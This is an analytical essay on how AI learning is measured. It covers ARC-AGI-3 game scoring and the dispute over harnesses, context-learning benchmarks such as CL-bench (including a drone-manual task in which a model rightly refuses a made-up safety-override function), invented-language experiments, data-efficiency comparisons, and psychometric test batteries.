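The test consists of 135 short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nobody tells the models or the human testers what the objects are, how they behave or what counts as winning.

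An agent in an unfamiliar game often has to find out first which object is the player. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent starting a seven-level game. The agent's briefing includes the guesses that a blue and orange square is the player (80% confidence) and that a yellow bar shows how many moves are left (75%). When the agent presses the up key once, an object moves five cells up and the status display changes, which fits both guesses.

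In the game ls20, the player carries a symbol to a goal. *Schema* (2026) describes what the agent has to discover along the way:

- The symbol must match the goal in both shape and colour, and some markers on the floor rotate it.
- Energy is limited, and the player can refill it at certain stations.
- A station works only once. An agent that played a batch of 43 moves on level 2 without checking its predictions didn't allow for this until afterwards.
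- By level 5, a marker moves around. The agent's final plan there has thirteen moves. It steps down and then up so that the marker meets it and rotates the symbol, then takes eleven more moves to the goal.

The first level of each game is a tutorial. Random key presses win the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries, but luck helps little on later levels, which require the player to combine what they have learned so far. Six of the thirteen people who tried ls20 finished all seven levels.

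The designers also wanted the games to differ enough that practice on one would help little with the next. They checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning by counting actions. A player who quickly works out the rules needs few of them, while one who tries everything needs many. The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level that the agent completes, it is:

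$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $h$ is the human baseline, in actions, and $a$ is the number of actions the agent took. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking is free. (The formula in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both put the maximum at 1.15.)

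Later levels count for more. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
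| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46, and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 43% for the game. Without the squaring it would have scored 52%. Another rule stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very fast. This agent completed levels with a combined weight of 10 out of 15, so it could not have scored more than 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

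On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because full runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that finishes exactly at that limit gets 4% for the level, and one that would have needed a few more actions gets 0%. A score near zero can therefore mean that a system cannot work out the game or that it is learning much more slowly than a person.

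### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. (The technical paper reports 486.) Participants earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. The organisers gave them the same information they gave the models and never mentioned AI.

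The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two counts when an even number finish. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best player out of ten. ARC Prize relaxed it after finding that one lucky early choice could decide the result on a level, and says its scoring changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

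The organisers say that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. They left out or revised any game that failed this test. However, players completed every level in only 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize recorded across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

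This supports part of a complaint by momom2, a forum user who called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The human score of 100% does follow largely from how they chose the games and the baseline. But the gap at launch was real, since even an average tester, at 48%, scored far higher than the most capable AI models available.

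### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize tested four leading models for the launch in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored lowest, at 0.1%. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every model. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was being compared with people who had done relatively well.

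The organisers had expected humans and AI to still differ in efficiency once an AI could finish the games. Instead, they found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. Astra wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked. Its notes for one game included a plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1.

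Astra was efficient in its use of actions, but it cost far more than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a harness that preserved its reasoning. The scores below show how much the choice of harness mattered.

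| When | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the same contest, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private set of the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, where contestants had to run their systems offline, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

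### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because it seemed inconsistent with the model's other results. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but it did poorly on simple puzzle games.

The company found two causes in the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 frames, fewer than some levels take.

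OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the start. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

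ARC Prize chose a bare harness to give every company's model the same conditions and to keep human ingenuity out of the score. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using only three of the games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. The organisers concluded that such a harness can contain a strategy that suits some games but fails on others, and that a future AGI shouldn't need this kind of harness.

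This is a good argument against giving a model strategies for the games, but a weak one against letting it remember its own reasoning, since the human testers remembered theirs. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every key press and had only short notes would probably do badly too. Retained reasoning and compaction are also general settings that OpenAI uses for ordinary work, so they contain no hints about ARC-AGI-3.

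Memory seems to have been Astra's main difficulty as well. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning effort setting ARC Prize used. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Keeping its reasoning between moves apparently affected its score much more than how long it thought about each move.

Other harnesses do help with the task itself. The one in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tells the model that later levels usually build on earlier ones and that the same actions always have the same results, both of which the human testers had to discover for themselves. It also tells the model to use as few actions as possible. The briefing in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* goes further. Before the agent makes its first move, software does part of what the game is supposed to test by measuring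 the objects on the screen and calculating how many steps away they are.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more general method. Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. With existing Claude models, it scored 99% on the public games in July, though they used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Because anyone can study the public games in advance, ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress towards AGI.

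Every score measures a model together with its harness, which fits Bennett's point about software and its surroundings. The right harness depends on the question. A shared harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, although it can still suit one model better than another. The harness that preserves reasoning gives better evidence of whether a system can learn as well as a person, provided that nobody has adapted it to the games. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses.

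Tools make it harder to compare AI systems with people. In one advanced setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and in a maze game with guards it built separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It would be fairer to compare this setup with a programmer using a laptop.

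### Games that people play for fun

The ARC-AGI-3 designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach in *AI GAMESTORE*. They argue that people invent games to practise the skills they need in life, so a system that could learn any game humans might design and enjoy would have most of the abilities humans need.

The researchers started with 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, kept popular and highly rated ones, and used a language model to pick those that would work as short browser games. Another language model then wrote simplified versions, which people played and helped to correct. Each game took about half an hour to produce, so the researchers can keep adding new ones. They tested 106 people and seven models on the first 100 games. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

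This number depends heavily on how they averaged the results. For each game, they set the median human score to 100 and scaled the model's score to match. They then took the geometric mean, which means multiplying the $n$ scores together and taking the $n$th root. For a model that scores 72 on one game and 1 on another:

$$\sqrt{72 \times 1} \approx 8.5 \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad \frac{72 + 1}{2} = 36.5$$

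The geometric mean limits the effect of a few very high scores, which is useful when a model can score many times higher than people at a simple game. However, very low scores reduce it sharply. All seven models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and typically scored 10% to 30% of the human level on the others. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 27 on the remaining 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5, but an ordinary average of 18.

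A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so the researchers counted every score below 1 as 1. The result depends on this floor. If the 35 failures in this example counted as 0.1 instead, the geometric mean would fall from 8.5 to 3.8. "8.5% as good as a human" would be a poor summary, although the models were clearly far behind people by any of these measures.

Each person had one two-minute session per game, in real time. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game every second while the model chose its next actions. The models had the same two minutes of game time but took at least twelve times as long as people to play it. Pausing gave them extra time to think, but they had to choose a full second of moves in advance, which is a handicap in a fast game. Slow reactions are unlikely to fully explain the models' low scores, because they did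 worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

Two minutes is also a short time to measure learning. The games were adapted from popular ones, so anyone who has played similar games on a phone starts with useful habits. A model may have read about the originals, but that is different from playing them. The test therefore measures how well a player handles a new version of a familiar kind of game more than it measures learning from scratch.

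All seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than the ones that made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems. GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. One game is a much smaller sample than a hundred, but the result suggests that newer models can handle some games made for people.

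### What such fast saturation means

The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100% in about nine months. Part of the rise came from how models were measured, because the official harness held them back and squared scoring made slow learning look like almost no learning. But the models also improved a great deal. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2%.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. Half of those 110 pass through AI companies' computers during testing, so there is a small risk of leaks. The contest used the other half, on machines with no internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using an openly available model that nobody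 had trained on the test games. The entry's agents learned each game by trying short sequences of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer could have prepared for the grid puzzles by asking a model to invent and solve puzzles, checking the answers automatically, training on the successful reasoning and repeating the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The organisers believe something like this happened, deliberately or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)", which matches ARC's numbering of the colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Outsiders can't tell whether later models had similar practice on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If they did, their high scores would partly reflect skill they already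 had.

Small specialised systems also raise doubt about whether these puzzles test general intelligence. In the 2026 contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The model in Frieder's entry had 176 billion parameters. The smaller model is clearly not a general intelligence, so narrow methods can evidently succeed at some of the puzzles, much as they did at chess.

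The pass is still meaningful, because a system that works out the rules and goal of dozens of unfamiliar games, in fewer moves than most people who manage it, has learned something during the test. Critics can no longer say that AI succeeds only when someone explains the task. But the games are short, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite way to win. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

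That is consistent with the organisation's own definition of AGI, which a system cannot meet by passing one test. Failures also need careful interpretation. ARC Prize called its human data "the receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. The claim may well have been right, but some of the gap between humans and models in that data came from a harness that discarded the models' earlier reasoning.

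ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones. The earlier tests used tasks that untrained people could solve in minutes, so a system that failed them lacked an ordinary human ability. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that only a few people would ever have, a system could fail it and still learn as well as most people.

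## Learning a new subject from supplied material

The ARC-AGI-3 games take minutes and come with no instructions, but people learn most subjects from books, manuals and teachers. A more direct test of the learnability standard is to give a model written material on a subject its training did not cover, then set it a task that it cannot do without the material.

### Three kinds of learning

A new clerk at an insurance office arrives with an education, reads the office manual on the first morning, and hardly needs it a month later. Language models can do something similar at each stage, but their stages are much more separate than a person's.

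- Learning during training uses enormous amounts of text, and most of it is over before anyone outside the company uses the model.
- Context learning uses new information in the input and lasts only as long as that information stays there.
- Lasting learning changes the system after deployment, so that it does better in later sessions. Developers can train the parameters further, or the harness can save notes and supply them again.

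Further training is expensive and can damage a model's existing skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Most tests with unfamiliar subjects therefore measure context learning.

### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, released a large test of context learning in February 2026. CL-bench has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. A context is a body of material, on average about 8,000 words long, and it contains everything a model needs for its tasks. Experts spent about 20 hours writing each context with its tasks and criteria. The material falls into four kinds:

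| Kind of material | Example | Tasks | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The legal system of a fictional country | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new programming language or an invented piece of mathematics | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 471 | 23.8% |
| Data and simulations | Measurements from which the model must work out a law | 199 | 18.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%.

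To prevent contamination, the experts invented material, altered real material (by changing a scientific definition, for example), or chose material too new or obscure for models to know well. To check that this had worked, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks. GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of them.

This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the answers, but weaker evidence that the tasks require learning a subject. A question can be impossible to answer without the supplied material and still only require looking up a fact, such as a train's departure time in a timetable.

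One of the published tasks shows the difference. It supplies the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and asks for the angle at which it entered. If the field points along the z axis, one can estimate the angle from the first time step by comparing the sideways movement with the movement along the field:

$$\tan\theta \approx \frac{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}{z} = \frac{6.494\times10^{-5}}{1.275\times10^{-4}} \approx 0.51, \qquad \theta \approx 27.0^\circ$$

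The measurements are new to the model, but the physics is in any textbook. GPT-5.2 got the angle right and still failed the task, because it did not explain the direction it had assumed for the field or state the units of the positions. (The units cancel out of the calculation.)

### A drone delivery

Another task comes closer to learning on the job. The model receives a drone programming manual from a fictional company, SkyNet Logistics, covering logging in, navigation, cargo and safety. It has to turn an operator's requests into simple code, using only functions that appear in the manual. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative.

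The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called `force_launch_override()`. A good answer has to do several things:

1. Notice that the manual contains no such function, and refuse to use it.
2. Write a lawful delivery plan in its place.
3. Include `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the manual makes compulsory.
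4. Fill in the details of this delivery, namely drone D-998 and Sector 4.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro spotted the fake function and refused. It then wrote a plan that left out the airspace request, although its explanation mentioned a related error code. The plan also never filled in the drone or the destination. The model met two of the four grading criteria, so it scored zero.

A supervisor would not let a trainee fly a drone based on that answer, so failing it is reasonable. But a trainee who gave it would have learned much of the manual, and a score of zero does not reflect that.

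### What the low scores measure

A model solves a CL-bench task only if it meets every criterion, and a task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a person met each criterion 95% of the time and their errors were independent, they would pass a task with 17 criteria $0.95^{17}$, or 42%, of the time. If they met each criterion 99% of the time, they would pass 84% of the time.

Mistakes in grading add up in the same way. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and human checkers found its judgements right in over 90% of a sample of 100. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria an answer met, a perfect answer to a task with 17 criteria would fail about 16% of the time.

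Dou and colleagues did not test any people for comparison. The experts who wrote the material already know it, and other people may lack the background to follow it. Dou and colleagues suggest giving newcomers to a field a fixed time to study, which would be a very useful experiment. Without a human comparison, we can tell from the 23.7% result that GPT-5.1 often made at least one mistake, but not whether it learns worse than a person.

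*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes. In the paper's run, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks, so forgiving one miss per task would have raised its score to about 37%.

They then sorted the criteria. Only 22.6% clearly tested the content of the answer, while 55.4% tested whether it followed local rules of form or procedure, and the rest were ambiguous. In their example, a model has to check a log of events. If an event number is missing, the context requires the report to contain the exact words `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that finds the gap but describes it in its own words fails.

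Nearly all of these rules can be traced to the context, so it is fair to grade on them, but the question seldom hints at them. Zhong and colleagues had the model list the rules before answering, then check its draft against the list and fix it. The lists covered 94.4% of the rules the graders used, and GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%. General self-criticism using the same amount of computing did not help, and rules from a different task lowered the score below the original.

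GPT-5.1 could evidently find most of the rules when told to look for them, but didn't reliably do so unprompted. A fair test could include advice to list the rules first, since teachers commonly give it and it reveals nothing about a particular task. Even with this help, the model failed almost three tasks in four. The score of 23.7% reflects carelessness as well as trouble with learning, and nobody has fully separated the two.

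### Later models and everyday material

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test from April, uses messy material from everyday life instead of manuals and rulebooks. One of its 405 tasks gives the model a long group chat about a book club dinner. The model has to follow changes of date and venue, work out who will come, and judge whether the final plan suits everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. Models often confused the people in group chats with one another. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports a later score of 22.2% for GPT-5.5.

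This is more like detective work than study, so it adds little evidence about learning a subject. The scores also come from models that are now out of date. GPT-5.5 did badly on ARC-AGI-3 too, only months before newer models did well. Scores on CL-bench may not have risen in the same way, but a low score for GPT-5.5 is poor evidence about what the best models can learn today.

### Invented languages and invented mathematics

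An invented language makes it easier to tell whether a model is following new rules or reproducing familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of fictional languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. They wanted to challenge the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They chose rare or unknown features so that a model following the rules would produce text unlike anything common in its training data.

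The researchers used three families of rules, because a model might seem to obey a rule for the wrong reason:

- Mentioning a feature in a prompt can make a model use it more, so one family separates mere mention from an instruction to use it.
- Another sets the usual links in meaning between words against an instruction that those links don't matter.
- The third asks for translations that keep the relations between the parts of a message while radically changing its form.

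GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen each produced 50 outputs for every rule and were tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. However, the models varied a lot, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced their outputs.

Zimmerman and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that models can act on the meaning of an instruction, and say it is not evidence of human-level understanding. An existence proof needs only some successes, so it is weak evidence of reliability. Prior exposure is also a problem, because the models have probably read a good deal about grammar and other invented languages, and a new combination of rules may contain familiar parts. An adult who studies a foreign language has a similar advantage. But following a few described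 rules for a page or so is much less than learning a language, which also takes a large vocabulary and the ability to keep up a conversation.

Among the rule systems in CL-bench, most models scored below 15% on invented mathematics, while every model scored above 29% on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 passed 40%. Models also did much worse at giving legal advice than at applying regulations, so knowing the general field doesn't explain the gap. Dou and colleagues point out that regulations read like a reference manual, so the model can find the right provision and apply it. Advice requires weighing evidence and deciding which principles matter. Invented mathematics is probably hard for a similar reason, because an early definition may affect every step of a proof without any step mentioning it.

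### How much data people and models need

A separate complaint is that models need far too much material to learn anything in the first place. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, makes the comparison for language. Suppose a child hears 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, until the age of four:

$$100 \times 60 \times 12 \times 365 \times 4 = 105{,}120{,}000 \text{ words}$$

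According to the essay, this estimate of 100 million words is ludicrously high, and the true figure is probably 10 to 100 times lower, or roughly 1 to 10 million words. Language models train on billions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even 10 billion tokens would be about 100 times the high estimate and at least 1,000 times the lower one.

The gap is real, but the model and the child differ in what they learn and what they learn from. The model also learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages from its text, while a four-year-old has learned to speak one or two. The child gets much more than words, since it sees the dog when someone says "dog", and people answer when it talks. A fairer experiment would train a model on only as many words as a child hears and test only its language. The essay asserts that the methods behind today's models could never learn a language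 from so little, but offers no experimental evidence.

Some people reply that evolution gave children their own pretraining. The essay rejects this for two reasons. Genes cannot store any particular language, because a baby learns whichever one it hears. The human genome also holds only about 700 megabytes of information, compared with about 12 gigabytes for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

These are good reasons to doubt that babies are born with a language model in their DNA, but they don't show that evolution contributed little. A ten-character password takes up almost no space, though finding it by trial and error might take billions of attempts. Similarly, a fairly short genome can describe a very good learner, and evolution needed an immense number of lives to find it. Counting only the few million words a child learns from leaves out that search.

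### The frozen-skills objection

The data gap leads to a more serious objection, that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and even a huge stock of skills can't replace that ability. A deployed model has fixed parameters, so its skills stay the same while the world changes. For example, a program with a fixed style might beat a champion at a strategy game over five matches, but over a hundred the champion would find its weaknesses, and the program would keep making the same mistakes.

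In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) accepts that larger models cover more tasks but argues that scale alone will never make them adaptable. People still have to choose the prompts and training settings, and a large model does not turn into a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) when that would suit the problem better.

The decision tree is not a strong example, because a model with a code interpreter can write one and run it. The Schema harness had models do something similar by writing each game's rules as a program. People can likewise draw a decision tree on paper without their brains turning into one.

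The best reply to the main objection is that it compares the wrong stages. Pretraining corresponds to evolution and upbringing combined, a slow and wasteful process that produces something able to learn quickly afterwards. We should therefore compare a model reading a manual with an educated adult reading the same manual, not with a newborn. Under Chollet's formula, however, this reply limits the credit a model can receive, because everything it absorbed in pretraining counts as priors and only what it learns beyond them earns credit.

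The two views predict different things:

| What the examiner changes | If skills are frozen | If pretraining produces a learner |
|---|---|---|
| The material contradicts what training taught | The model falls back on its old habits | The model mostly follows the material |
| The model gets more practice within a session | It improves little on unfamiliar tasks | It improves steadily |
| Training becomes larger and broader | The model gains mainly on tasks close to its training data | It learns unfamiliar subjects from less material |

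The evidence is mixed on whether models use the material they are given. In the invented-language experiments, models followed rules that went against their habits, but not reliably. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures.

GPT-6 Astra quickly mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games. Unless it had already practised on very similar games, this suggests that models can learn from practice within a session rather than only repeat skills they learned in training.

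Evidence on the third prediction is harder to get, because outsiders rarely know how a company's training changed from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 did worse on CL-bench than GPT-5.1, but two products from one company are a poor test of scale. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same known text and measure how much instruction each needs to learn a subject the text leaves out. Models trained only on old texts make part of this possible, since researchers know roughly what those models cannot have read.

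### Learning that lasts

Comparing pretraining to an upbringing doesn't answer the whole objection, because people go on learning after they grow up. Suppose a model reads a topology textbook in its context and passes an exam, but keeps none of what it learned when the session ends. The model meets the learnability standard if that standard only requires reaching a human's skill when given the right material, but not if it requires acquiring the skill, keeping it and building on it.

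People forget what they learn, but they usually relearn it faster than they learned it the first time. A student who needed 40 hours to learn some topology might need 10 to relearn it two years later. A model with no lasting memory needs the same material again, however many times it has read it before. An examiner could measure relearning by teaching the system a skill, ending the session, teaching it something else, and then recording how much help it needs to recover the first skill. The examiner should also retest the system's older skills, in case learning new ones has damaged them.

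Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests part of this ability. It has 301 tasks in six sequences, and rewards systems that use what they learned on earlier tasks to do better on later ones. Of the 12 systems on its leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average reward, 0.196, using a method labelled "ICL", the usual abbreviation for in-context learning. GPT-5.4 with the same method scores 0.189. Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, scores 0.185 and costs more to run.

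The leading system improves by learning from its context, without changing its parameters. That is a sensible way to get through a sequence of tasks, but we can infer little from it about what a system would retain after a year of work. The differences between the top systems are also small, and all of these models are older than the ones that finished ARC-AGI-3.

A system that could keep everything it had read in its context might not need lasting learning, but the models tested on CL-bench were far from able to do this. Most solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts above 32,000. Some of the drop may be because the longer tasks were harder in other ways, since *CL-bench Life* found no strong link between context length and success. But 32,000 tokens is only about 24,000 words, which is less than a short novel and far less material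 than a research mathematician draws on from twenty years of study.

Saved notes are a more practical substitute, and whether they count depends on what the examiner is testing. If the claim is about the whole system, that includes the harness that writes and retrieves the notes, and it would be odd to disqualify the system for keeping its memory in files. The examiner should still take into account how much the system has to reread. A doctor may sensibly look up a rare drug, but one who has to reread the anatomy textbook before every appointment has learned medicine less efficiently than other doctors.

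## Test batteries adapted from human psychology

A test of one subject or one kind of puzzle misses most mental abilities. Psychologists therefore measure people's intelligence with a battery, a set of short tests of different abilities such as vocabulary, memory for digits and rotating shapes in the mind. Since 2025, two large groups of researchers have proposed doing the same for AI systems. Both proposals rely on about a century of research on people, and some of the reasons a battery is informative about a person may not apply to a machine.

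### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two tests at 0.45 to 0.50, which is moderate on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that either score predicts the other perfectly.

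Factor analysis is a way to summarise it. Suppose a person's score on test $i$ combines a part $g$, which is the same for every test that person takes, with a part $s_i$ that belongs to that test alone:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + \sqrt{1-\lambda_i^2}\; s_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the test depends on $g$, the general factor. Under this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every pair correlates at 0.45, each loading must be $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67, and $g$ accounts for 45% of the variance in people's scores on each test. In real batteries, $g$ accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Researchers don't observe $g$ directly, so they work backwards from the correlations to the loadings that best reproduce them.

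The correlations between test scores that define $g$ don't require a general mental ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric $g$, a statistical regularity, from psychological $g$, a real capacity that causes it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how psychometric $g$ could exist without psychological $g$. If each test drew on a random 45 of a hundred unrelated small skills, two tests would share about 20 skills and correlate at about 0.45, even with no general ability.

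The general factor also describes differences within a population. A single person or machine that takes a battery produces only one list of scores, and correlations between tests can't be calculated from one list.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges human abilities in three layers. The general factor is at the top, and about 16 broad abilities are below it, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing and short-term memory. Each broad ability covers several narrow abilities, which individual tests measure. A mental rotation test, for example, measures a narrow ability within visual processing. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this model, at least loosely.

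### A score out of a hundred

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model into a test for machines in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a system at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the model.

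"A Definition of AGI" divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. It grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Supply the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
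| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
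| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

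In their definition of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to saturate or contaminate than an ordinary benchmark, but it also means that two examiners can reasonably give the same model different scores.

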